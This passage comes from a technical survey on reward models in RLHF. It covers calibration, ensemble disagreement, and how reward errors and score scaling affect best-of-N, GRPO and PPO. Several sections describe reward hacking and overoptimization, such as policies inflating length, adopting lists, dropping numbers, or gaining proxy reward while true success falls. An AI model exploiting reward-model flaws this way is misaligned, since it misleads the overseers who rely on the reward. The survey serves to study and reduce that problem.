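Two other measures did distinguish A from B. A's AUC, the probability that a random successful attempt scores higher than a random failed one, was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third of B's. B gave low scores to many successful attempts and high scores to many failed ones.

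The final model, SWE-RM, has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. Shum and colleagues compared it with two earlier verifiers on 32 attempts at each of 500 problems:

| Agent | Verifier | AUC | ECE | Solved, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 0.223 | 51.2% |
| | DeepSWE | 0.758 | 0.124 | 53.2% |
| | SWE-RM | 0.783 | 0.051 | 62.0% |
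| Qwen3-Coder-Max | SWE-Gym | 0.752 | 0.283 | 65.4% |
| | DeepSWE | 0.740 | 0.139 | 66.2% |
| | SWE-RM | 0.768 | 0.047 | 74.6% |

A single attempt solved 51.6% of the problems for Flash and 67.0% for Max, so the SWE-Gym verifier's choices were slightly worse than picking an attempt at random. That verifier separated successes from failures better than DeepSWE's but had about twice the calibration error, so better separation doesn't always come with better calibration. SWE-RM's large lead in the last column may be due more to the length of the attempts it can process, which is up to 256,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for the SWE-Gym verifier and 76,000 for DeepSWE's.

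The researchers then trained a policy with different kinds of feedback. Combining SWE-RM's score with test results solved 54.8% of the problems on the main benchmark, against 51.8% for test results alone. They also tried a poorly calibrated reward model that was about as good as SWE-RM at picking the best attempt. The resulting policies scored as follows on four other benchmarks:

| Feedback | SWE-Bench Live | SWE-Bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-Bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
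|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

These are large differences, but calibration may not be the cause. The poorly calibrated model also had a lower AUC and trained on 5,000 attempts, while SWE-RM trained on about 100,000. Verifiers A and B each trained on 20,000 attempts, but A's data had two successes for every failure and came from several agents and several collections of problems. B's had one success for every four failures and came from another company's agent and a single collection.

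A cleaner experiment would recalibrate verifier B with a curve that preserves the order of its scores, then repeat the reinforcement learning. The verifier's AUC and its choice of the best attempt would stay the same, so any improvement would come from calibration. Shum and colleagues do not report this experiment.

Some of the calibration error probably came from the balance of the training data. In another experiment, the ECE on Flash's attempts was 0.080 when the data had two successes per failure and 0.349 when it had one success per eight failures, while the AUC fell only from 0.805 to 0.778. A model trained mostly on failures will tend to give low scores to an agent that succeeds half the time. A pairwise reward model can't make this error, because a constant added to both scores cancels in the margin. All the training settings listed for SWE-RM specify a single epoch, so the study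 provides no evidence about overtraining.

### Does miscalibration bias the policy update?

Shum and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Reinforcement learning makes each sampled attempt $\tau$ more likely in proportion to its reward. With the reward model's score $r(\tau)$ as the reward, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi(\tau)\big],$$

where $\nabla \log \pi(\tau)$ is the direction that makes the attempt more likely. The ideal update would replace $r(\tau)$ with $c(\tau)$, which is 1 if the attempt truly succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the model is calibrated, the average of $c$ among attempts with score $r$ is exactly $r$, and the researchers conclude that the two updates are equal on average. If it isn't, each attempt gets the wrong weight. When only 60% of the attempts with a score of 0.9 succeed, each of them counts for 0.3 too much.

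Calibration is not enough for the two updates to agree. A model that gives every attempt the policy's average success rate on that problem is perfectly calibrated, but its average update is zero because all attempts at a problem get the same score. Calibration makes the updates equal only if, among attempts with the same score, success is unrelated to the direction of the update.

Calibration isn't necessary either. Adding 0.3 to every score leaves the average update unchanged, because the average of $\nabla \log \pi(\tau)$ over the policy's own attempts is zero. The team's training method also subtracts the mean reward of the 16 attempts at each problem and divides by their standard deviation. When the reward model is the only feedback, this removes any constant shift or uniform stretching of the scores. Scores that are all ten times too small would make the updates less noisy before this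 normalization, contrary to the researchers' claim that miscalibration always makes them noisier.

The argument does apply to uneven miscalibration. If a reward model overrates some attempts more than others, the differences between rewards within a group are wrong. Normalization can't correct them, and a single temperature may not either.

### Measurements from February 2026

Two studies from February 2026 measured the calibration of reward models trained on ordered quality levels instead of with the Bradley-Terry loss. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used 186,000 answers from real chatbot conversations. A language model sorted the users' next messages into levels of satisfaction, from rejecting the answer to explicitly approving it, and the reward model trained for one epoch to predict the level.

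*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes OPRM, a reward model that gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The predicted chance that one answer beats another is the chance that the first answer's rating is higher. A second version was also trained on labels that marked answers as good, normal or bad.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Basis of the ECE |
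|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 71.5% | 8.8% | Pairs, after rescaling |
| WildReward | 77–78% | 2.8% | Pairs, after rescaling |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, without reward training | 69.6% | 26.7% | Three quality levels |
| OPRM 32B | 81.0% | 10.6% | Three quality levels |
| OPRM 32B with quality labels | 90.9% | 5.2% | Three quality levels |

(The range for WildReward covers its two sizes, 4 and 8 billion parameters.)

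Peng and colleagues fitted two numbers, $a$ and $b$, on half of the test pairs, set the confidence to $\sigma(a \cdot \text{margin} + b)$, and measured the ECE on the other half. This method, Platt scaling, is temperature scaling with an added constant. Their figures therefore show only the miscalibration that remains after this correction, so a uniform difference in confidence can't explain the gap between 2.8% and 8.8%. But the two models also differ in their training data and underlying language models, so the ordered levels may not be the cause.

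WildReward's margins also helped identify doubtful rankings. Keeping only the pairs with a margin above 0.2, about half of the total, raised accuracy to 87%.

The OPRM figures compare the predicted quality level of single answers with labels checked by GPT-4o and people. The version with the lowest error had trained on labels of the same kind, which gave it an advantage on this test. The comparison didn't include a Bradley-Terry model, so it can't show whether ordinal training gives better calibration.

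### When the Bradley-Terry loss causes the error

Calibration can be poor even with unlimited data and ideal stopping. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) showed this with a model that predicts events rather than preferences. A simulated robot arm pushes a cube past an object, and a small language model gives a probability for each of 12 outcomes. The researchers knew the true probabilities because they had simulated 80 variations of each push. Before the experiment, the model's estimates of the chance of an accident were off by only 2.4 percentage points on average.

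They then continued training with comparisons, in which a simulated judge saw the actual outcome and chose whichever of two proposed outcomes was closer to it. Bradley-Terry training on these choices moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the 80 variations.

Suppose outcomes 1, 2 and 3 lie in a row. Outcome 1 happens 80% of the time, outcome 3 happens 20% of the time, and outcome 2 never happens. Outcome 2 beats outcome 3 whenever outcome 1 happens, because it is closer to outcome 1. It also beats outcome 1 whenever outcome 3 happens. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the three outcomes probabilities of about 66%, 25% and 9%. Outcome 2 gets a quarter of the probability because the fit depends on how often each outcome wins comparisons, not on how often it happens.

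Stopping earlier would not have solved the problem. Each run ended when its held-out loss stopped improving, and the shift was already 33 points with only 16 comparisons per push. Training moved the model close to the optimum of the loss, which had been calculated in advance. Training on the same comparisons with a loss that included the judge's rule eliminated the shift.

A reward model's probabilities are supposed to predict who wins a comparison, but a Bradley-Terry model cannot fit every set of preferences. In the small example, outcome 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 1 beats 3, each 80% of the time. The score gap between 1 and 3 must equal the sum of the other two gaps, so no set of scores can produce 80% for all three pairs. The best fit predicts 73%, 73% and 87%, and temperature scaling does not help because the best temperature is already 1. If people's preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry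 model in this way, some miscalibration will remain at every checkpoint.

Shi and colleagues' results also show that ECE can stay small when some predicted probabilities are badly wrong. Averaged over the 12 outcomes, it rose only from 0.002 to about 0.04, although about 40 percentage points of probability had shifted to the wrong outcomes on pushes with uncertain outcomes. The outcome the model rated most likely was still correct about as often as before. But a safety rule that rejected pushes above a fixed accident probability now wrongly rejected 13% of pushes, up from 2%. Choosing a new threshold fixed this, but it required the true probabilities that the comparisons were meant to replace.

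### What a low calibration error can hide

The number of bins affects ECE. With few bins, errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin, as in the example of mathematics and style. With many bins, each holds few pairs, so the gaps are partly noise. This noise raises the estimate because ECE averages the sizes of the gaps and ignores their signs. By a rough calculation, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 3 points on 500 pairs spread evenly over five bins, and about 0.7 points on 10,000. A developer comparing checkpoints on a few hundred pairs should therefore ignore differences of a point or two.

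A useless model can also be calibrated. If a reward model gives all answers nearly the same score, it predicts about 50% for every pair and is right about half the time, so its ECE is close to zero. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest ECE could pick one from the first few updates, before the model had learned anything. The Brier score and the loss after temperature scaling don't have this problem, because both also measure how well the model tells answers apart.

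When each pair has only one label, the ECE also can't be used to distinguish disagreement among people from errors by the model. If a model is 73% confident about a group of pairs and ranks 73% of them correctly, people may be split 73 to 27 on every pair, or they may all agree and the model may be wrong about 27% of the pairs. The ECE is zero either way, but in the second case a policy can exploit the model's errors. A model calibrated to GPT-4o's choices may also be badly overconfident about people's choices.

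The hardest problem is that the policy's answers change during training. LeVine and colleagues tested a small open reward model on the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues. Its accuracy was 72.3% and its ECE was 14.5 points. When they translated the summaries into French, Spanish or German, accuracy fell to 65.7% on average and the ECE rose to 20.0 points. When they translated only the posts being summarized, accuracy fell by two points, but the ECE also fell, to 10.8 points.

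They also replaced, inserted and deleted random words in the summaries. With a moderate number of changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became more overconfident. With many changes, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on the original summaries, although the researchers note that the original labels may no longer apply to such damaged text. The reward model was most overconfident about summaries that were somewhat unfamiliar but still readable, which is probably what a policy produces as it moves away from its starting point. A temperature fitted on ordinary held-out pairs would be too low for those outputs.

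Fitting a new temperature on freshly labeled answers from the current policy would help with a general rise in the reward model's overconfidence, but not with rare flaws, which barely affect either the ECE or held-out accuracy.

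## Disagreement between reward models

Held-out pairs can fail to expose rare flaws in a reward model, but a second reward model may not share those flaws. If two reward models with comparable scores disagree sharply about an answer, at least one of them is wrong, and a developer can see this without new labels. Policies trained against several reward models usually do better than policies trained against one. But disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the reward models make, and researchers have hardly tested disagreement as a way to decide when to stop training a reward model.

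### Building an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately for the same task. Its members can differ in several ways:

- **Random seeds.** A developer can train every member on the same pairs and change only the random seed, as Coste and colleagues did.
- **Data.** A developer can give each member a separate part of the data, or a random sample of it. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, gave each comparison a weight of either 0 or 2, chosen at random for each member, so that each member ignored about half the comparisons.
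- **Pretraining.** Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times with different seeds, and fine-tuned each copy five times. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.
- **Scoring heads.** A cheaper ensemble puts several heads on one shared language model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) freezes the language model, trains only the heads, and uses their spread to help decide which answers to have labeled.

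Reward models in an ensemble agree where data are plentiful because they all have to fit the same comparisons. If labelers preferred clear summaries to rambling ones in thousands of pairs, no model can reach a low loss without learning that preference. But the data provide little evidence about the right score for an answer unlike any in the training set, so that score depends more on chance factors such as the starting weights.

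Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with similar held-out accuracy can still prefer different answers. For a given task and model size, the standard deviation of held-out accuracy across their 25 models was at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time, for both summaries and dialogue. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of the policy's answers became less similar, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

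### Combining five scores

Let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be the members' scores for one answer. The three usual ways to combine them are

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i, \qquad r_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{penalized}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i - \bar r)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer. Suppose that five reward models score two answers to the same prompt:

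| | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3.0, 2.8, 2.6, 2.4, −0.8 | 2.0 | −0.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Answer B | 1.6, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.004 | 1.5 |

A has the higher mean score, although one member scores it very low. B has the higher worst-case and penalized scores. With $\lambda = 0.1$, A's penalized score would be 1.8, which is higher than B's.

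These formulas assume that the models' scores are comparable. Bradley-Terry training does not guarantee this, because each model can have a different constant added to its scores for all the answers to a prompt. These constants can change which answer has the highest minimum or penalized score, though not which has the highest mean. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small term to the loss, $\eta\,(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r))^2$, which pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

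Overconfidence also changes how heavily the variance term penalizes disagreement. If extra training doubles every score, the mean doubles but the variance quadruples, so the same $\lambda$ penalizes disagreement twice as heavily relative to the mean. A developer who tunes $\lambda$ on an early checkpoint must therefore retune it, or rescale the scores, before using a later checkpoint.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift weight toward the members with low scores, but pays a cost of $\beta$ times the KL divergence for doing so. The resulting score is

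$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big).$$

This approaches the mean when $\beta$ is large and the worst case when $\beta$ is close to zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the penalized score with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

The paper recommends that value of $\lambda$ as a default, with $\beta$ set to the policy's KL coefficient, but this can give absurd results. At $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is 5 and answer A's penalized score is −8, far below any member's score, whereas the exact formula gives −0.64. The paper acknowledges that the approximation can fall below the lowest member's score and that a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%. It reports no policy training. Coste and colleagues successfully used $\lambda$ values of 0.1 and 0.5, but at the KL coefficient of 0.01 that worked for them, the default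 would be $\lambda = 50$.

### Three uses, unequally tested

A developer could use disagreement to choose a reward model checkpoint, for example by training several models and keeping the epoch at which they agree most closely on the policy's answers. No published study seems to have tested this. Models that have learned almost nothing can easily agree closely, just as they can easily have a low calibration error.

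Most published work uses disagreement to penalize answers whose reward is uncertain, either in best-of-N sampling or during policy training. Several experiments have compared this with using a single reward model.

The remaining use of disagreement between reward models is deciding when to stop training the policy. The evidence is mainly one experiment in which a gap between two reward models appeared and one brief report of an ensemble that gave no warning.

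### Penalizing uncertain answers

Coste and colleagues used ensembles of five reward models, each trained for five epochs. They combined the models' scores using the mean, the worst case or a penalized score. In best-of-N sampling with 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules raised the final gold score above the average for a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% when 25% of the labels were flipped. The mean led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy, but the other two rules showed none.

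Percentage gains in a reward score depend on where its zero lies, so win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensemble's best-of-12,500 answer higher than a single reward model's about 58% of the time. When the ensemble's members had 1.3 billion parameters, the figure was at least 72% for both the mean and the penalized score.

In PPO without a KL penalty, optimizing the worst-case score or the penalized score reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a KL penalty of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that its final gold score suffered. Ensembles of four or five models worked better than ensembles of three, and the team expected little further gain from larger ones.

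They also found that, with noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5 times during PPO when the policy trained on the mean score, but only about 20% when it trained on the penalized score. The policy trained on the mean was moving toward answers that some members overrated, and the penalty largely prevented this.

Running five reward models on every sampled answer takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three full reward models with one model that had three scoring heads, and PPO reached similar gold scores with both. Other researchers estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) adds an uncertainty estimate to a single reward model, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each score in best-of-N sampling.

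### Errors that every member makes

In Coste and colleagues' simulation, the gold model both labels the pairs and scores the results, so the labels can't contain a systematic bias that the scores lack. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences for summaries and dialogue, and on labels of factual consistency for a third task. They evaluated the results with a larger T5 reward model and with PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that was not trained on the preference data.

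Ensembles helped here too, and more diverse ones helped more. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the summary chosen by a single model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. The summary chosen by an ensemble's mean score won 87.3% of the time when the members shared pretraining and 90% when their pretraining differed. Taking the lowest score generally did slightly worse than the other rules, and taking the mean was usually the best or close to it. That may be because these researchers drew at most 64 answers per prompt, which put much less pressure on the reward models than the 12,500 drawn by Coste and colleagues.

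But some errors survived even in ensembles with different pretraining:

- In dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of answers in the preference data had that format, whether people had preferred or rejected them.
- Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post.
- When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which leaves less to get wrong.

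Every ensemble member gave these changes higher rewards, so a disagreement penalty could not have prevented them. Evaluation with PaLM 2 also showed more overoptimization than evaluation with the larger T5 model, which was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble and probably shared some of its errors.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a simple model of the problem. Suppose member $j$'s error on an answer is $c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all $k$ members and the $u_j$ are independent. Then

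$$\text{variance of the mean's error} = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{k}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\text{Var}(u).$$

Disagreement measures only the errors specific to each reward model, and averaging reduces only those errors, not the error the models share. With five members and a variance of 0.5 for both the individual and shared errors, the mean's error has a variance of 0.6 and the expected disagreement is 0.4. If the shared error's variance rises to 5, the expected disagreement is still 0.4. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a matching conclusion for policies, that an ensemble with enough members leads to the policy that suits the members' average, including its bias.

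If all five reward models in an ensemble give an answer a score of 2, the answer may deserve a 2, or it may deserve a 0 and all five models are wrong. The scores are identical in both cases, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish the two. The developer needs outside evidence, such as human labels or a program that checks the answer.

Afrin and Shihab measured errors against a separate reward model and found that an ensemble of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models. That figure is probably too low, because any error in the separate model looks like an error shared by all four. They also used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. Choosing by mean score gave a correct answer 10% of the time, and none of the five alternative rules differed from this by more than chance could explain. This is a weak test, because the model that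 wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time.

Even errors that members don't share may produce little disagreement. Gleave and Irving trained an ensemble on comparisons of summaries. They drew the labels from another reward model so that they knew the true probabilities. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's actual error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. They suspected that the shared pretrained model made the members too similar, and the later gains from separate pretraining support this.

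### Stopping the policy with a second reward model

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues split their preference pairs between two reward models, trained the policy against one and scored it with both. To give both scales the same zero, they subtracted each model's average score on the same few thousand held-out samples. After roughly 150,000 training samples, the model used for training began to give higher scores than the other. Bai and colleagues repeated the experiment with sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters and concluded that larger reward models were more robust. They did not report using this comparison to stop training a policy.

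If a developer did use it that way, the appearance of a gap would probably be too early a signal. Here is an invented run:

| Policy checkpoint | Model used for training | Second model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The gap between the two models' scores opens at checkpoint 2, but the second model's score rises until checkpoint 3. As with training loss and held-out loss, the time to stop is when the held-out measure starts to get worse, which can be later than when it first falls behind. A gap can also appear because one reward model is more confident and spreads its scores more widely. Fitting a scale for each model's scores on the same held-out pairs, as in temperature scaling, would remove that part of the gap.

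The check leaves each reward model with half the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that Bai and colleagues' two models started from the same pretraining, which probably made the gap between their scores too small. In that case, the second model's score could keep rising after the policy's answers have started to get worse.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) describes a possible example. A 3-billion-parameter policy learned to complete household tasks in a text game, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. A process reward model scored each action by how likely it was to lead to success, based on 10,000 earlier attempts. After 400 training steps, the policy's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while its reward on validation tasks kept rising.

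Choudhury then trained several reward models on different parts of the data to see whether they would reveal the problem, but all of their scores kept rising too. This is a serious failure for the method, because the models had different data and the true success rate was known. However, Choudhury gives the result in one sentence without figures. The gap between the scores could have widened as they rose, and Choudhury does not report whether it did.

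### Does overtraining make members disagree?

The answer probably depends on whether the members train on the same data. In the three-armed bandit, one unlucky comparison out of 1,001 makes a bad answer, arm 3, beat the best one, arm 1. Suppose that one ensemble trains every member on all the comparisons, while another has two members with half each. These are the margins of arm 1 over arm 3, which should be 1:

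| Gradient steps | Every member, all the data | Half with the unlucky comparison | Half without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 600 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| 6,000 | −2.0 | −2.7 | 0.5 |
| 60,000 | −4.4 | −5.2 | 0.5 |

The members trained on different halves of the data disagree more and more, which would warn a developer about arm 3. The members trained on all the data become confidently wrong together. Different starting scores don't help for long. If arm 3 starts a point too high in one member and a point too low in another, their margins differ by only 0.04 after 60,000 steps. This is consistent with Soudry and colleagues' theorem, in which linear models trained on the same separable data approach the same direction whatever weights they start from.

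Real reward models can disagree even when they train on the same labels. In Coste and colleagues' ensembles, members trained on the same flipped labels disagreed much more than members trained on clean labels. Presumably each network generalized differently from the wrong labels. Every member had trained for five epochs, so this comparison shows the effect of label noise, not of longer training.

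Verhoeven and colleagues' memorization score comes closest to measuring disagreement between reward models trained on different data, because it compares models that trained on a pair with models that did not. But they measured it only after three epochs, and only on pairs from the dataset, not on the unusual answers that a policy finds.

No published study seems to have measured how disagreement changes as reward models train for longer. Such a study couldn't rely on the variance of raw scores, which grows with confidence even if no ranking changes. It could instead use rank correlation or count how often two models choose the same best-of-N answer. It would also need gold scores or human labels, because the models could agree more either by improving or by learning the same mistake.

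An ensemble may also benefit from longer training than a single model if its members make different errors. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) tested this on image classifiers, choosing the number of epochs by the loss after combining models and adjusting their predictions. On one dataset with noisy labels, this rule gave epoch 30, while choosing by the loss of single models gave epoch 10. Between those epochs, the loss of single models rose from 1.04 to 1.19, but the loss of the combination fell from 0.93 to 0.89. Results on the other datasets were mixed.

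For reward models, the only hint comes from *Scalable Ensembling*, which trained the members of its full ensemble for three epochs to maximize performance but needed only one epoch for the version with a shared language model. A developer who plans to average the scores of several reward models should therefore choose the epoch with the lowest held-out loss for the averaged score, since that loss may keep falling after each member's loss has started to rise.

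## How reward model errors change the policy

A reward model's scores can put the wrong margins between answers, rank the answers in the wrong order, or both. Wrong margins affect only some methods of training a policy, and a developer can often correct them by rescaling the scores. Ranking errors affect every method, and strong optimization favors the answers that the reward model overrates most.

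### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, PPO with a KL penalty tries to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \log[\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)] + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into $J$ cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

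$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a similarly short proof. Physicists know $\pi^*$ as the Boltzmann distribution. Dymetman notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered results from control theory and reinforcement learning.

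The reward and $\beta$ enter the formula only as the ratio $r/\beta$. Multiplying every reward by $c$ therefore has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. If extra training triples every score, training with $\beta = 0.3$ has the same optimal policy as training on the old scores with $\beta = 0.1$.

Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to give either of two answers, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy gives the higher-scoring answer with probability $\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin. It gives that answer 73% of the time when the margin is 1 and 95% of the time when the margin is 3, whether or not the answer is the better one. These are also the reward model's predicted probabilities, so in this case its overconfidence passes directly to the policy.

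A more confident reward model can still improve the policy on average. If the better answer is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and the reward model ranks 70% of prompts correctly, the policy's average quality is 0.59 with margins of 1 and 0.68 with margins of 3. The larger margins make the policy worse on the prompts the reward model ranks incorrectly, but those are only 30% of the total. They also move the policy further from its starting point, raising the KL divergence from 0.11 to 0.50.

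### When overconfidence does harm

Write $q(y)$ for the true quality of an answer and $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$. Differentiating the formula for the best policy gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[q] = \text{Cov}_{\pi^*}(q, r).$$

True quality rises with optimization as long as it has a positive covariance with the reward model's score across the policy's current answers. If the reward model ranks every possible answer correctly, this covariance can't be negative, so inflating the scores never lowers true quality. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a closely related result, that the best policy under a correctly ranked reward always improves on the starting policy. The theorem assumes that the starting policy has some chance of giving every answer and that some answers are better than others.

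No real reward model ranks every answer correctly. Here is an invented prompt with one ranking error:

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| Flawed | 1% | 0 | 2 |

The starting policy's average quality is 0.30. Now compare this reward model with a later checkpoint that has doubled every score. The best policy's average quality is:

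| $\beta$ | Original scores | Doubled scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

Doubling the scores helps at $\beta = 1$, where the policy had not yet made full use of the reward model. At $\beta = 0.5$ it nearly halves the quality, because the policy then gives the flawed answer most of the time. The two checkpoints rank the answers identically, so doubling $\beta$ along with the scores restores the original results. Retuning $\beta$ can't remove the ranking error, which limits quality to about 0.64 at any setting.

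### Which methods depend on the scale of the scores

**Best-of-N sampling** uses only the order of the scores. Apart from ties, it gives each answer a probability of

$$N\,\pi_0(y)\,F(y)^{N-1},$$

where $F(y)$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that score lower than $y$. *BOND* (2024) points out that this is also the best policy under a KL penalty if $\log F(y)$ replaces the score, with $N$ setting the strength of the penalty. Any transformation that preserves the order leaves $F$ unchanged. In the example, best-of-10 has an average quality of 0.88 and best-of-256 has 0.08, with either checkpoint.

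The same invariance is possible when training the policy's weights. *BOND* and *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) train a policy to imitate best-of-N sampling, so neither objective depends on how widely the scores are spread. *BOND* conjectures that this makes reward hacking less likely. Soft best-of-N does depend on the spread, because it chooses among the $N$ answers at random, with probabilities proportional to an exponential of the score.

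**Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)**, a variant of PPO that DeepSeek used for its reasoning models, samples a group of $G$ answers to each prompt and replaces each reward $r_i$ with

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation. If the scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the values of $A_i$ are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Tripling the scores changes nothing, as Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, note. GRPO applies its KL penalty separately, so inflated scores don't weaken it. The price is that GRPO has a different optimum from the formula above. With groups of two, $A_i$ is always 1 for the higher score and −1 for the lower, which leaves only the ranking.

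In larger groups, uneven overconfidence still matters. If the top score in the example is 9 instead of 3, the values become −0.85, −0.57, −0.28 and 1.70. The ranking stays the same, but training now makes the second-best answer less likely instead of more likely. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that no answer's value in a group of $G$ answers can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, however extreme its score, but that one extreme score can erase the differences among the others. An overtrained reward model that gives a few answers extreme scores could therefore distort GRPO even though its general overconfidence has no effect.

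Because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, it also magnifies small differences, including any that are just noise, when a reward model scores all the answers to a prompt almost alike. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this in language model agents, where a bonus term with a tiny coefficient could dominate the updates when every attempt in a group had failed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two methods that avoid the division, so the scale of the scores stays in the update. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the mean reward of the other answers.

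PPO with a fixed $\beta$ is sensitive to the scale of the reward scores unless the developer normalizes them, because larger scores make the KL penalty relatively weaker. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports that the policy earned higher rewards and moved further from its starting point when researchers weakened the penalty directly. Inflated scores should have the same effect.

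Practice varies between PPO implementations, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Normalizing the scores before subtracting the penalty removes uniform inflation. But *REINFORCE++* (2025), a simpler relative of PPO, subtracts the penalty first and then normalizes the result over the whole batch. This divides the score and the penalty by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change and inflated scores still affect the policy. Some early PPO implementations adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen KL divergence. This should also cancel uniform inflation, because each KL divergence corresponds to one value of $r/\beta$ and so to one best policy.

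| Method | All scores tripled | Uneven stretching, same order | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | No effect | No effect | Affected |
| GRPO, groups of two | No effect | No effect | Affected |
| GRPO, larger groups | No effect | Affected | Affected |
| PPO, scores normalized before the penalty | No effect | Affected | Affected |
| PPO or RLOO, fixed $\beta$, no normalization | Affected | Affected | Affected |

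The entries for best-of-N and GRPO follow directly from their formulas. The PPO entries describe the best policy under the penalty, and real training runs usually stop before reaching it.

### Why strong optimization favors overrated answers

Split the score into quality and error, $r(y) = q(y) + e(y)$. The best policy under a KL penalty is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{q(y)/\beta}\,e^{e(y)/\beta}.$$

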